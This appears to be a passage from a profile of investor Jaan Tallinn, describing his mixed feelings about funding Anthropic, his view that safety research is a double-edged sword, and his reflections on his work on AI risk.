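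He says he had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up AI. He turned down a seat on the board and suggested Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI, for one. In 2026 he explained that a seat would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He had also kept his money out of OpenAI, although he offered to support its safety research. These choices suggest that he already had doubts before the pause letter failed.

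Tallinn has also played down his part. In an earlier Manifold interview, from around 2024, he said that his main constraint was not to accelerate the companies he invested in, and that he was always a small investor. That may describe most of his investments, but not Anthropic, where he supplied about a fifth of the round he led. His comments to Semafor the year before were more candid and fit the facts better.

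He is now more troubled by what safety research has done. In the same interview he called it a "double-edged sword", because companies use nearly every advance in safety to make AI more capable. Someone who understands a model better can also make it cheaper or stronger. By 2026 he was saying that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that people in the field can be fairly sure of having an effect, but much less sure that it is good. If he is right, Bostrom's calculation about adding 100 people to each field was too optimistic.

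Tallinn's doubts go against his financial interest, which makes them more credible. Hsu mentioned an estimate that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic was worth about $10 billion. The estimate came from an AI program, and Hsu said it could be totally wrong. Tallinn did not comment on it, but the stake is surely worth a great deal. Yet in 2023 he wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train models, and he said he was not sure anyone should be doing the work Anthropic does.

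He is honest about his doubts, but he still does not know what would have happened without him. He told Manifold that if he gave up and spent his time dancing, his hobby, humanity would be about 80% doomed. He declines to give a figure for what happens if he keeps working, partly to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy. He evidently believes that his efforts make a difference, but he gives no way to tell how large it is.

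He is more willing than most investors to say he enjoyed himself. In the 2026 interview, he said the first ten years of his work on AI risk were fascinating because he could talk to philosophers, learn about the mind, and take part in "crazy-sounding startups" that were making surprising progress. He said the work is now "just a job" in which he mostly talks to politicians who do not understand what is going on.
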